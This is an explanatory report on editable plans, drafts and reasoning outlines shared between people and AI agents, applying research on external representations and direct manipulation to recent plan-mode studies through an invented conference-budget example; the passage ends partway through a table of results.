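# Editable documents between people and AI: what research on external representations and shared workspaces predicts

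## What an editable document between a person and a model is

An intermediate document is a readable, editable text or structure that a large language model produces before its final result to guide its later work. A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When software gives it tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and lets it run for many steps on its own, people call it an agent. A one-line request to an agent can start hours of work. An intermediate document, such as a one-page plan, lets the user correct the agent's assumptions before that work starts.

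Take an invented case. A user asks an agent to organise a small conference, and the agent writes a plan:

1. Fix the date and the city.
2. Set the total budget at 20,000.
3. Shortlist venues.
4. Invite the speakers.
5. Book the venue (9,000), the catering (7,000) and the speakers' travel (4,000).

The user opens the plan, changes 20,000 to 15,000 in step 2 and tells the agent to go ahead. The three sums in step 5 still add up to 20,000. A human assistant would probably notice and either ask or trim the bookings, but what a model will do is much less clear.

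The plan is supposed to hold only what currently stands, while the chat around it keeps everything in order of time. Anyone who wants to know the budget from the chat has to find the last message that mentions it and hope that nothing later overrode it. *Working Through Representation* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes four mismatches between transcripts and how people work. First, people work with single claims, or with explanations pieced together from several messages, but a chat is divided into whole messages. Second, a chat records which message followed which, but not which claim supports which. Third, it does not mark which decisions are still current. Fourth, to use any of this in the next request, the user has to gather the pieces and put them into a new prompt. Anthropic's lesson for engineers, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, recommends revising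 a plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could carry out the change from the plan alone.

Whether a document is intermediate or a finished output depends on its use, not its format. An email draft is an output if the user sends it, but an intermediate document if the user trims it and hands it back as the basis for a longer letter. In the conference case, the bookings are the result, though the plan may well be kept after they are made. Similarly, in Anthropic's lesson, engineers store the approved plan with the code so that a later review can check the finished changes against it.

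Four main kinds of editable document are in use in late 2026. An agent plan lists an agent's proposed steps. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and writes a plan that the user can edit before the work begins (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*; Cursor, *Plan Mode*). A specification sets out what a program should do and how. The coding tool Kiro splits it into three files for requirements, design and tasks. A canvas is a draft in an editing pane beside the chat, where the user can type changes directly or highlight a passage and ask for a rewrite (Google Cloud, *Create documents, slides, and web apps in Canvas*). An editable reasoning outline, found mostly in research systems, shows the steps by which a model works towards an answer. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype in which the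 outline is a tree whose nodes users can add, edit or delete before the model responds.

OpenAI launched its canvas in October 2024 because, according to *Introducing canvas*, chat is limited for projects that need editing and revision. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that the GPT-5.5 models would no longer have canvas and that editable "writing blocks" inside the chat would replace it. One user objected in *Canvas again*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the blocks preserve pieces of text, whereas canvas had preserved "the work and its structure". A writing block still fits the definition if the model draws on it later. But it stays at the point in the transcript where it first appeared, which brings back some of the problems that Chen and colleagues describe.

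### How an edit reaches the model

A language model processes a shared document only when it runs. Each time, the surrounding software supplies a stretch of text, called the context, and the network turns that text into activations, the numerical states from which it computes the next words. A user's edit changes only the file until the software includes the edited text in the context for a later run.

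In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) found that a plan in Claude Code is an ordinary text file with no added structure. The tool that the agent uses to leave plan mode reads the plan from disk rather than taking its text as input, so it includes any edits the user has made to the file by then. Anthropic documents a keyboard shortcut that opens the plan in a text editor for this purpose. ChatGPT's writing blocks work similarly. According to OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*, edits save after a short delay, and ChatGPT can then use the latest version when the user asks the next question.

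The handover can fail. In *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a bug report on a version of Cursor from October 2025, a user corrected some file paths in a plan and asked an agent to fetch documents according to the plan. The agent put them under the old paths. The reply on Cursor's forum said this was a known issue and that manual edits did not always sync when agents executed or changed a plan. The user could not tell whether the model had never received the new paths or had received them and not followed them, and these two faults need different fixes.

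After a model receives the new text, the old text may still be in its context. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan mode for Excel and compares it with a non-planning agent in a study of 24 people. In plan mode, one agent writes the plan and a second carries it out. The second agent can read the plan and update the status of its steps but cannot rewrite them, and both agents share the whole conversation history. If the conference agent worked like this, its context could contain the new figure of 15,000 in the plan and the old figure of 20,000 several times in the chat. Claude Code has an optional setting that clears the planning context when the user approves the plan. This removes the old figure, but also every reason and preference that came up in conversation and wasn't written in the plan, which is why Anthropic's test of the engineer who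 never saw the chat matters.

The model itself can also bring back an old version. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let users correct a model's written reasoning, then join the corrected text to the original question as a new prompt. In early trials, the model could still follow the corrected steps with the same wrong continuation as before, which they attribute to the new prompt's close resemblance to the old one. To prevent this, their software marks the edited words for emphasis, cuts whatever follows the edit down to its headings (or removes it if there are none), and masks the numbers outside the edited part. Another model can then rewrite the whole text for clarity. Applied to the conference plan, this would keep the 15,000 and remove the three sums from step 5 before the model read it. That would remove the conflict, but also the division of money between venue,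 catering and travel, which the user had read and left unchanged.

An edit affects the network's internal representation, the form in which the model itself holds information, only indirectly, when the model reads the changed text and produces new activations. The network wrote the plan, but the activations behind it are not on the page, just as the user's own picture of the conference is not. This is easy to forget with a reasoning outline, because it looks like the model's thinking. In Hippo the user is a step further away, since a separate prompt to GPT-4o first sorts the raw reasoning text into topics and branches. Only an experiment can show whether the model's decision changes to match an edit. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests this by altering an intermediate structure and comparing the decisions before and after.

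### The loop of writing, reading, editing, acting and updating

The model writes the document, the person reads and edits it, the model acts on it, and someone updates it. These steps repeat until the work ends.

How a document is written limits what people can do with it later. Kumar and colleagues told their agent to keep its plan to seven one-sentence steps and leave out low-level detail, so that people would find it easy to read and edit. But a user cannot correct an assumption that is not in the plan. Ronacher reports that Claude Code's instructions call for a plan short enough to scan and detailed enough to execute, though meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet.

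The user can edit the document directly or ask the model to change it, either in the chat or through comments on particular passages. Kiro's users can send all their comments to the agent at once. If the user asks the model to cut the conference budget to 15,000, the model may also revisit step 5 while it rewrites the plan. Typing the new number directly gives the user exactly the wording they wanted, but nothing prompts anyone to revisit step 5.

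A model can carry out all or part of a plan. In the Excel prototype, a user can run the plan through step 4 and inspect the spreadsheet before continuing. Many research systems don't act on anything outside the document. Chen and colleagues compared 58 recent papers and found that most of the systems let an agent change the document or diagram itself, while a smaller group used it to guide consequential changes elsewhere, such as to a manuscript. Coding agents routinely use a plan this way to guide changes to code.

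The document has to be kept consistent with both the latest edit and the work as it was actually done. Step 5 of the conference plan doesn't match the latest edit, and the same problem occurs in real products. According to Kiro's *Best practices*, a user who has edited the requirements must then ask for the design to be updated to match and press a button labelled "Sync Files" to create the new tasks. A user who skips this is left with a task list for the old requirements. According to *spec-kit-refine*, a volunteer extension to another specification tool called Spec Kit, plans and tasks become outdated without warning when the specification changes. This source is promoting an extension, but Kiro's instructions imply much the same problem. To keep the plan consistent with the work, Anthropic's lesson tells engineers to update it whenever the implementation departs from it, in the same commit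 (saved set of changes), and suggests a script to enforce this.

Actual work seldom follows the steps of the loop in order. Cursor recommends that users who dislike what the agent has built undo the changes, make the plan more precise and run it again. This takes the work from acting straight back to editing. Chen and colleagues also allow the relations in their model to operate in different orders.

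### Four senses of sharing

To say that the user and the agent share the plan can mean four different things.

1. They have the same text. The user sees 15,000 in step 2, and the document in the model's context has 15,000 there too. The Cursor bug was a failure at this level.
2. They read it the same way. The user may intend 15,000 to cover everything, while the model treats it as the budget for venue and catering and expects the speakers' travel to come from somewhere else.
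3. They act on it the same way. Asked what the budget is, the model may correctly answer 15,000, and still book for 20,000 because step 5 lists the sums.
4. They know that they do. The user has good reason to expect the agent to trim step 5, and the agent has good reason to treat that as what the user wants.

The fourth sense is close to common ground, which researchers on conversation describe as what collaborators know and know that they all know. It is unclear what "know" should mean for a model, but at a minimum the context must contain a record of the agreement, such as a question from the agent ("Shall I cut the bookings to fit?") and the user's answer. Without that record, the agent may still do the right thing, but the user will have to check.

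The third sense does not depend on the second. A spreadsheet program does not interpret what the number 15,000 means, but when someone changes it, every formula that refers to that cell recalculates in the same way each time. An executable notation is one whose effect is fixed by a program, so that an edit always has the same defined result. If step 5 had contained formulas that divide up the figure in step 2, the clash could not have happened. An edit to a plan in English has no guaranteed result, so the user relies on the model to read it as a colleague would and act accordingly.

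### Why research on human-computer interaction bears on these documents

People wrote plans and marked up each other's drafts long before language models existed, and researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and work through them, have theories about every step of the loop. Three bodies of their work are relevant. The first concerns external representations, meaning information held outside the head, on paper or screen, in a form that people use to think, and the related idea of distributed cognition, which treats thinking as spread across people and their tools. As Chen and colleagues summarise this literature, a representation shapes both what a person can perceive and what operations the person can perform on it, so the literature can be used to predict how the form of a plan affects its reader. The second concerns shared workspaces, where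 several parties see and change the same objects, and how collaborators there keep up with one another. The third concerns mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the software may take the next step, so it bears on when an agent should act, ask or wait. Most of this work assumed that the other party was either a person, who could answer questions and had a lifetime of ordinary knowledge, or a program with a fixed notation. A language model accepts any English sentence, as a person does, but unlike such a program, it doesn't guarantee that an edit will have a defined effect. When the software works, the user and the model share the text, but they may not share its meaning. A theory that assumes shared meaning may therefore be good at predicting how the user reads the plan but bad at predicting what happens to step 5.

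## How the form of a document changes what a reader can notice

When the user cut the conference budget to 15,000, step 5 already listed three sums that add up to 20,000. Whether a reader notices the conflict depends partly on care and partly on layout. Cognitive scientists studied the effect of layout closely in the 1980s and 1990s. They worked with pulleys, puzzles and video games rather than plans, but their results suggest when an editable document will help its reader.

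### Equal information, unequal effort

Two documents can hold the same information and still be very different to use. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each one from the other. They are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are only informationally equivalent, because a reader can see the peak of the curve on the graph but has to search for it in the table.

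Larkin and Simon divide the reader's effort into search, recognition and inference. The reader searches for the items needed for a step of reasoning, recognizes that they match a rule they know, and applies the rule to infer a new conclusion. The form of a document has a large effect on search and recognition but much less on inference, as long as the reader knows equivalent rules for each form.

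Larkin and Simon's first example is a problem with three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, in which the solver must find the ratio of the weights that keeps the system at rest. The solution takes seven inferences. They modelled a solver who works from a list of sentences and found that this solver has to check 138 items along the way. They then gave every item a location, as in a drawing, so that the solver could move from a rope to whatever it touches. This removed almost all the searching, though the solution still took seven inferences. The count comes from a model with an assumed search strategy, not from timing people, so it helps explain where the effort goes but doesn't measure how much time a drawing saves.

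The first inference in the count requires 25 checks because its rule holds only if the weight hangs from no other rope, and the solver has to go through every item to be sure of that. Similarly, a user who has just changed a budget in a plan has to read every other step to be sure that none relies on the old figure. That takes a few seconds in a five-step plan, but most people probably won't do it for one number in a plan of several pages.

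A second example, from geometry, is about recognition. The problem asks for a proof that two triangles are congruent, but the text describes only the lines that form them. A solver working from the text has to construct the points, segments and angles one by one, while one who draws the lines sees the triangles. The clash in the conference plan is like those triangles. No sentence mentions it, and it exists only as a relation between steps 2 and 5. Unlike the geometry solver, who knows there is something to find, a user correcting a budget may think the job is done.

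This doesn't make diagrams better than text in general, because a form helps only as far as its reader can use it. A chess expert sees an open file, a clear line of squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only empty squares. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may lack the rules for getting information from them. Scaife and Rogers, in *External Cognition*, were also wary of the popular belief in the value of pictures, because researchers had studied at length how pictures help people but had no clear idea of the mental processes involved.

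### Rules to remember and rules built into objects

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested a similar idea on people using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three objects of different sizes between three places. Their version had three main rules. The player may move only one object at a time, may put an object only where it will be the largest, and may take only the largest object from any place.

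In the central experiment, 18 students each solved three versions of the puzzle with the same underlying rules. In one version, the objects were oranges on plates, and students had to remember all three rules. In another, they were rings on poles, so students couldn't take a ring from under another one and didn't need to remember the rule about taking the largest. The last version left only one rule to remember because it used full cups of coffee, which had to be stacked with larger cups on top of smaller ones. A small cup set on a large one would spill the coffee.

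In Zhang and Norman's experiment, students solved the puzzle faster, in fewer moves and with fewer errors when more of the rules were built into the objects. The difference between oranges and coffee was statistically significant on all three measures, but the difference between rings and coffee was not significant on any. Every error broke a rule that the student had to remember. The cups also seem to have helped students find a good strategy, getting the smallest object to its destination first. Students did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games, compared with 11 with oranges and 10 with rings.

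Two further experiments, with 24 students each, varied the number of rules. When the students had to remember all the rules, the three-rule puzzle could take ten times as long as the one-rule puzzle, adjusted for the number of moves each required. When the objects enforced every rule except the one about moving one object at a time, nobody made an error. Zhang and Norman argue that holding rules in memory uses up capacity that people need for planning ahead.

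In the conference plan, "the bookings must not exceed the budget" is like the rules the students had to remember with the oranges. A numbered list neither displays nor enforces it. A spreadsheet could show the overspend, and a booking form that refused any payment above the budget would enforce the rule much as the pole does. In a last experiment, with 36 students, Zhang and Norman used size, colour or position to carry the information that the puzzle's rules depend on, and students played fastest and most accurately with position. This suggests putting a booking next to the budget that pays for it rather than marking both in the same colour, though a result from a three-piece puzzle may not hold for a working plan.

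Few students could state the built-in rules after playing, so people can follow a constraint without knowing what it is. Someone who relies on a well-made spreadsheet may be lost when they have to change the plan outside it. A rule that seems to be built into the objects may also depend on what the reader already knows. Nothing physically stopped the students from spilling the coffee. Zhang and Norman acknowledge that this rule worked because the students were playing waiters and knew that waiters shouldn't spill coffee on customers' tables.

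### Rearranging things in order to think

So far, this section has treated the document as fixed while someone reads it. Kirsh (2010), in *Thinking with external representations*, asks why people given a diagram or a set of instructions underline, point, mutter and move things around instead of just sitting and thinking. This activity adds no information that they couldn't, in principle, have worked out in their heads.

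Part of Kirsh's answer is that people do each piece of thinking wherever it takes the least effort, in the head or on paper. Keeping the two in step also takes effort, which is why cooks follow a recipe with a finger. Inexperienced cooks often set out their ingredients in order of use, and people who assemble furniture do the same with the parts, so that they don't have to remember the order. Making something visible also forces decisions. The phrase "a right-angled triangle" leaves the lengths of the sides open, but anyone who draws one has to choose them, and each choice makes the next question more concrete. A visible structure also gives several people something to point at. Kirsh describes a choreographer who had colleagues draw a three-dimensional shape over a video of his body, so that viewers could ask about its edges and corners instead of each imagining a different shape.

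Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found this behaviour even in the video game Tetris, where players have very little time to fit falling shapes into rows. Players rotated shapes more often than they needed to. Sometimes they moved a shape to the left and then back again, which left the game unchanged, but they could learn enough from the move to justify the lost time. Kirsh and Maglio call such a move an epistemic action, meaning a physical action whose main purpose is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable. They distinguish it from a pragmatic action, which brings the person closer to the physical goal.

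People may edit a plan to change what the agent will do or only to help themselves think. Suppose a user moves step 5 next to step 2 to compare the figures. On paper this would be harmless, but an agent may treat the new order as an instruction to book the venue before making a shortlist. Kirsh's cooks could arrange their ingredients however they liked because moving them didn't start the cooking. A plan that an agent will carry out needs a similar period in which changes have no consequences. Plan mode provides one because the agent waits for approval, but if the user forgets to move step 5 back before approving, the agent will still get the plan in the wrong order.

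### The conference plan in three forms

The same edited plan could appear as a paragraph:

> The total budget is 15,000. After fixing the date and city, we will shortlist venues and invite the speakers. We will then book the venue for 9,000 and the catering for 7,000, and pay 4,000 towards the speakers' travel.

The numbered list from the beginning of the report is slightly better than this because it keeps the three sums together in a numbered step, so people can refer to "step 5" and find it quickly. But both forms are what Larkin and Simon call sentential, meaning that the items follow one another in a single sequence, and the reader must notice unprompted that two of them are related. The numbering may even do some harm if it makes each step look complete in itself.

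A table with linked cells is different:

| Item | Amount | Source of the amount |
|---|---:|---|
| Total budget | 15,000 | The user typed it |
| Venue | 9,000 | The agent typed it |
| Catering | 7,000 | The agent typed it |
| Speakers' travel | 4,000 | The agent typed it |
| Left to spend | −5,000 | Budget minus the three bookings |

Before the edit, the last row showed zero. Now it shows −5,000, so the user can see the clash without searching or adding anything up. Of the three forms, only the table exposes it. The table and the list are informationally equivalent, because anyone could work out the remainder from the list, but the table takes much less effort to use. It doesn't show which figure is out of date, though. The bookings may be right, and the user may have cut the budget too far.

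The cells could also be linked by percentages. If the table gave the venue 45 per cent of the budget, the catering 35 per cent and the travel 20 per cent, the edit would change the three amounts to 6,750, 5,250 and 3,000. The table would no longer show a clash, but the clash itself might remain, because no venue has offered a price of 6,750. The formulas also add a decision that was never in the list, which is to keep the proportions the same whatever the total.

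Thomas Green and Marian Petre, who studied visual programming languages, developed a vocabulary for comparing forms in this way. They called its terms cognitive dimensions, and four are particularly useful for plans. A hidden dependency is a link the reader cannot see between two parts of a document, such as steps 2 and 5. Viscosity is the effort needed to make a change. Visibility is how easily the reader can bring the relevant parts into view, preferably side by side. Premature commitment means having to decide something before the necessary information is available. The conference plan also has this problem, since it sets the total in step 2 and looks at venues only in step 3.

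These dimensions affect one another. In the numbered list, the user can change the budget with a few keystrokes, so the plan seems to have low viscosity. But finishing the change takes up to three more edits in step 5, and the user has no reason to make them because the dependency is hidden. An easy first edit combined with a hidden dependency produces stale figures. The table with percentages removes those extra edits but requires a premature commitment to the proportions. It may also create a new hidden dependency, because spreadsheets normally display a cell's value and not its formula, so a calculated 6,750 looks just like a price quoted by a venue.

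To correct a plan, a person has to find the relevant fact, recognise that it is wrong, change it, and carry the change through to everything that depends on it. An editable document makes only the change itself easier, so editability should help only when the form of the document also makes the relevant facts and dependencies visible. The best test of this would be whether people catch more mistakes and leave fewer outdated figures behind. Most recent studies have instead measured whether people like the document better.

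### Do people catch more mistakes, or only feel more capable?

Pang and colleagues had 16 people use both Hippo, the tree-shaped reasoning outline described earlier, and an editable plain-text version of the model's reasoning. Each person considered two everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who don't want help. Because people could edit both versions, the ability to edit can't explain any difference between them.

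The participants preferred the tree in several respects. On scales from 1 to 7, their average rating for control over the reasoning rose from 4.19 with plain text to 5.75 with the tree. Ratings for how well they could make sense of the reasoning rose from 5.19 to 6.44, and for awareness of its assumptions from 4.69 to 6.25. Ratings for whether the layout made the logic easy to understand rose the most, from 3.44 to 6.00. One participant said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Only four of the 16 added experiences or opinions of their own when using the plain text. These results are consistent with the prediction.

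But the tree differed from the text in more than its form. Hippo stops at certain points to ask the user for information, such as their budget for a trip. All the participants answered these questions, but they rarely edited the tree where Hippo hadn't asked for anything. The questions may therefore explain much of why participants felt more in control. A list that asked the same questions might do nearly as well, but Pang and colleagues didn't test one.

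Pang and colleagues also didn't measure accuracy, which would have been difficult because the dilemmas had no correct answer. Participants felt more confident about their decision after using the tree (6.06 against 5.06), but there were no significant differences in how satisfied they were with the model's response, how cautiously they read it or whether they could see themselves using the system in future. Higher confidence is welcome only if the decisions are also better. When the user points at a sentence in the response, Hippo highlights the parts of the tree that match it in meaning. The researchers note that this match isn't evidence of cause, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the highlighted reasoning produced the sentence. The reader would then see a dependency that may not exist, which is the opposite of a hidden dependency.

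The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), a study that gave people mathematical word problems with known answers. The new format splits a model's solution into steps that a person can check separately. Each step states its goal, premises and partial result, and clicking a premise highlights the earlier steps it came from. A reader who finds a mistake can comment on that step, and the model then rewrites everything after it while keeping the steps before. In terms of the cognitive dimensions, the format makes dependencies visible and lowers viscosity, so it should do well.

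Eighty people took part, 37 with the new format and 43 with ordinary step-by-step text. Each saw four solutions, two of them wrong. The new-format group rated their format higher for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and ease of use (6.09 against 5.69), and both differences were statistically significant. But they weren't better at the task. They judged 62 per cent of the solutions correctly, compared with 68 per cent in the other group. When someone had recognised a wrong answer, their feedback led to a correct one 36 per cent of the time with the new format and 60 per cent with ordinary text. Neither of these differences was significant, so the study doesn't show that the new format made people worse.

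The new format may also have made mistakes harder to notice. Schröppel could calculate the rate of successful corrections only for people who had recognised at least one wrong answer, which was 13 of the 37 people with the new format (35 per cent) and 24 of the 43 with ordinary text (56 per cent). A chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold. The two groups also read different solutions, since each format needed its own prompt, and the mistakes in one set may have been easier to see. Still, nearly two thirds of the people with the new format found no mistakes, even though it was designed for checking, so their high ratings for usefulness are weak evidence of accuracy.

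Schröppel suggests length as a possible reason. The model has to repeat information to make each step complete in itself, so the solutions came out about three times as long as the ordinary ones. Larkin and Simon's analysis would explain this well, because the reader saves some searching between steps but has far more text to search. Another possible reason is that a link from a premise to an earlier step shows where a number came from, but not that the number is wrong. The −5,000 in the conference table shows the conflict itself. If that difference matters, then showing dependencies is necessary but not enough, and designers should look for forms in which a mistake produces something visibly odd. However, few mistakes can be reduced to a subtraction, and a solution that misreads the question may be consistent throughout.

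Chen and colleagues studied many more forms, and longer use. The four mismatches between chat and work described earlier closely fit the older theory. In terms of the cognitive dimensions, a chat has many hidden dependencies and poor visibility of the current state of the work.

Their comparison of 61 systems from 58 papers shows how differently designers have dealt with this. Orality, a tool for organising spoken ideas, draws explicit links between ideas that conflict, which is close to what step 5 needs. IdeationWeb shows which idea grew out of which. In most systems, an agent could help add or revise individual items, but in fewer could it help reorganise existing items. If these tools held the conference plan, more of them would let an agent add a note to step 5 than regroup the whole plan by cost. The comparison records the features that each paper reports, but not whether they helped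 anyone notice more.

For the three-month study, Chen and colleagues built MalleableSpace, a large canvas on which people and agents can place notes and documents, group them and draw labelled lines between them. Seven experienced users of agents tried it in their own work and made 43 canvases, the largest with 629 items. One of them used it to sort software issues, with colours for their status and lines for their dependencies, and an agent then changed the code according to the conclusions reached there. Another began with a tree but gave it up, saying that "starting with structure is a shackle". This user preferred to leave the material in a mess until an order emerged and then had an agent tidy it up. This is a clear complaint about premature commitment, since a tree can show how ideas depend on one another only after someone has decided how they do. It counts against the idea that more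 visible structure is always better.

A third user arranged interview findings in columns and asked an agent to group them by theme. The groups seemed too loose, so the user and the agent merged them into three. This resembles the rearranging that Kirsh describes, except that the agent did much of the moving. If part of the benefit comes from deciding where each thing goes, as Kirsh's account suggests, people may lose some of it when an agent does this for them. But judging someone else's arrangement is also a way of thinking, and with 629 items it may be the only practical one. The study can't settle this because it had no comparison group, the researchers kept improving the tool while people used it, and the participants chose which cases to discuss. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether such tools improve people's results.

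The evidence for the prediction is therefore uneven. People feel more able to understand and control a document when its form shows them what matters, and being able to edit it helps them little if they can't see where to begin. The older experiments make it plausible that they also catch more mistakes, but the one recent study here that measured this found no gain.

### When the reader is a model

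The theory behind these predictions concerns human readers. Larkin and Simon wrote of an inference program that could be "human or computer", so their definitions don't exclude an AI model. But a form's value depends on what its reader can do with it, and Larkin and Simon could assume a lot about what people can do. For example, they assumed that the eye picks out the shapes in a diagram with almost no effort.

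A language model usually receives the conference table as one long sequence of text, with characters marking the edges of the cells. By Larkin and Simon's definition, that is closer to a list of sentences than to a diagram. But unlike their imaginary list reader, the model doesn't have to go through the items one at a time and can relate a word to any earlier word in its context, so their count of 138 checks doesn't predict how difficult a task will be for a model.

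The software that connects the agent to the document also affects how much of the form reaches the agent. It may pass on the values in a spreadsheet's cells but not the formulas. When a user of MalleableSpace makes a request from a particular spot on the canvas, the software points the agent to items that are near that spot, joined to it by a line or inside the same frame. The agent can look further, but it may not use a note that the user has moved to a far corner as a reminder to come back to it. Chen and colleagues write that "visible does not imply grounded", meaning that an agent doesn't necessarily act on what is on the screen.

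The −5,000 in the last row is hard for a person to miss. The same characters may lead a model to trim the bookings or return a question about them, or they may have no effect. Experiments on human readers cannot show which of these will happen.

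## What people do when they can edit a model's plan or draft

The user in the conference example opened the plan, found the budget and changed it, but in some recent studies, many people who could edit a model's plan left it as it was. A theory from 1985 gives reasons to expect both behaviours.

### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Most early software worked like a conversation: the user typed a command and the machine typed an answer. Ben Shneiderman gave the name "direct manipulation" to a newer style, in which people point at objects on the screen and move them. He listed its features: the objects of interest stay in view, the user acts on them physically instead of typing commands, and every action is quick, reversible and immediately visible in its effect. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) wanted to explain why this style often felt so much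 easier. They thought a list of features didn't explain the feeling, so they looked at the mental effort that the user saves.

A person who wants something from a machine has to turn that goal into actions the machine accepts. Hutchins and colleagues call the distance between the goal and those actions the gulf of execution. The person then has to work out from the machine's output whether they got what they wanted, and the distance between the output and the goal is called the gulf of evaluation. In their example, an operator wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank but has only a meter showing the current level, so the operator has to read the meter several times and subtract. If the meter showed the rate instead, the operator could read it directly.

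They also distinguish software that lets users talk about a hidden world from software that gives them a small world to act in. In a conversation, people can refer to earlier remarks, but "one cannot operate upon what has been said". A chat with a model is a conversation in this sense, and an editable plan turns part of it into an object the user can operate on.

This suggests that editing should take less effort than prompting. Someone using the chat has to say which figure to change, whereas someone editing the plan only has to type the new one. But the advantage should hold only for requests that apply to a specific part of the document. "Make it feel less corporate" takes seconds to type in the chat, and no step of the conference plan is the obvious place to put it. In 1985, the conversational alternative to direct manipulation was usually a command language with a small fixed vocabulary.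 A language model accepts any sentence, so conversation is a stronger alternative now.

The theory also suggests that a long, plausible document should be hard to check. The plan lists steps, but the user wants to know whether the conference will be affordable and whether anyone will enjoy it. Like the operator with the meter, the user has to work out what they want to know from what they are shown, and every extra step adds to the work. Plausibility adds a problem that Hutchins and colleagues had no need to consider, because their meter shows the true water level, though it may be awkward to read. A plan shows only what a model proposes to do, and a model can write a mistaken step in the same tidy prose as a sound one, so the writing gives the reader no hint of which steps to check.

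An editable plan also lets the user change the steps without providing the immediate feedback of direct manipulation, which makes it easy to judge an action on a screen. Hutchins and colleagues point out that when a computer prints a list of files, changing a name in the printed list does nothing to the file. Similarly, if the user deletes "Book the venue" from a plan, the deletion has no visible effect on the task until the agent runs.

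### Many liked being able to edit, and few did it

Kumar and colleagues studied the Excel plan mode in February 2026. The 24 participants used spreadsheets regularly and had some experience with AI tools, but almost none had used an agent in a spreadsheet. Each did one task in Plan Mode and a similar one in Act Mode, in which the agent starts work at once. Some participants made a personal budget and a weekly schedule from scratch. Others used large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film. All participants had about 15 minutes for each task, and both modes used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

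Only two of the 24 people edited the plan in its panel. Ten changed the first plan in some way, so at least eight of them did it by asking in the chat, even though the editable steps were in a panel just above. Six used a button that runs only part of the plan. Yet 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps. One said "it's like creating a game plan" and that they could add whatever was missing.

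The eight who used the chat are some evidence against the idea that editing is the easier way to express a wish. They may have chosen the chat because it was familiar and the panel was new. It would also matter what they asked for. In the paper's illustration of the tool, a fictional user deletes an unwanted category of expenses in the panel but asks for a new chart in the chat, as the theory would predict.

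The agent's questions mattered more than the editing. In Plan Mode, the agent first read the workbook and asked about anything ambiguous, and participants answered 88 of its 99 questions. Kumar and colleagues then recorded every requirement that participants expressed in the conversations and what had prompted it.

| What prompted the requirement | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing; the user volunteered it | 3.1 | 4.3 |
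| A question from the agent | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Reading the plan | 0.7 | – |
| Seeing the changed spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The figures are averages per task. Reading the plan prompted people to state less than one requirement each, while the questions prompted about four. People had already said most of what they wanted to say by the time the plan appeared, so they spent fewer turns refining the finished spreadsheet in Plan Mode (1.4) than in Act Mode (2.2). But they took more turns overall (5.3 against 3.6) and more time (10.4 minutes against 8.8), so Plan Mode mainly moved the conversation earlier. The model also generated fewer tokens (pieces of words) in Plan Mode, about 11,000 compared with 17,000 in Act Mode.

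The two modes produced similar spreadsheets. The typical budget contained 9 kinds of feature in Plan Mode and 10.5 in Act Mode, and in the tasks with data, participants based their choices on about the same number of columns in both. When asked about each spreadsheet separately, 22 people were very satisfied with the one from Plan Mode and 23 with the one from Act Mode. But when asked to choose between the tools, participants preferred Plan Mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration. This preference was strong among those who built something from scratch and weak among those who analysed data. The nine people who had stated the most requirements at the start preferred Act Mode on some questions and enjoyed it more. One participant felt that, if the tool required so much planning, "I might as well just do that myself."

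The study has several limitations. As in the study of Hippo, participants got the questions and the editable plan together, so an agent that asked good questions and then started work might have done as well. The experimenter demonstrated the plan panel before the task, while Act Mode needed no demonstration, and people may well praise a feature they have just been shown. The tasks were short, and the time limit may have prevented some later changes. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since released a plan mode in Excel, and they mention this as a possible source of bias.

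The greatest difficulty is that none of the tasks had a right answer and no plan contained a known mistake, so we can't tell whether the 14 people who changed nothing had overlooked something. (They were not necessarily the same 14 who praised editing.) Kumar and colleagues suspect some automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system suggests. They think the agent's questions and its unchanged plan may have steered people towards what the agent treated as important. They also argue that unused controls have value because people like to feel that they could step in. That feeling is reasonable, but the controls help people correct a plan only if they would notice a problem with it.

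### When the plan contains a mistake

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people would notice flaws in an AI agent's plans. Its 248 participants, recruited online, worked through six everyday tasks with the agent in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. The researchers knew which three of its plans were sound and which three were flawed.

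The experiment had four groups of about 60 people. Participants in two of the groups could edit the plan before the agent carried it out, and the other two groups could not. In one group of each pair, participants could approve or correct every action as the agent worked, and in the other the agent ran by itself.

Editing was much more common here than in the Excel study. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one of their six plans. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split a step in two 126 times. But the conditions also differed from the Excel study. A tutorial taught participants how to edit, the plan appeared on a separate editing screen, they had no chat where they could ask for changes, and they earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan. People evidently will edit a plan when editing is presented as their task.

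People's edits helped less than one might hope. He et al. scored every plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered the whole task with all the necessary details.

| Task | Agent's plan | Average after editing, in the two groups | Effect of editing |
|---|---:|---:|---|
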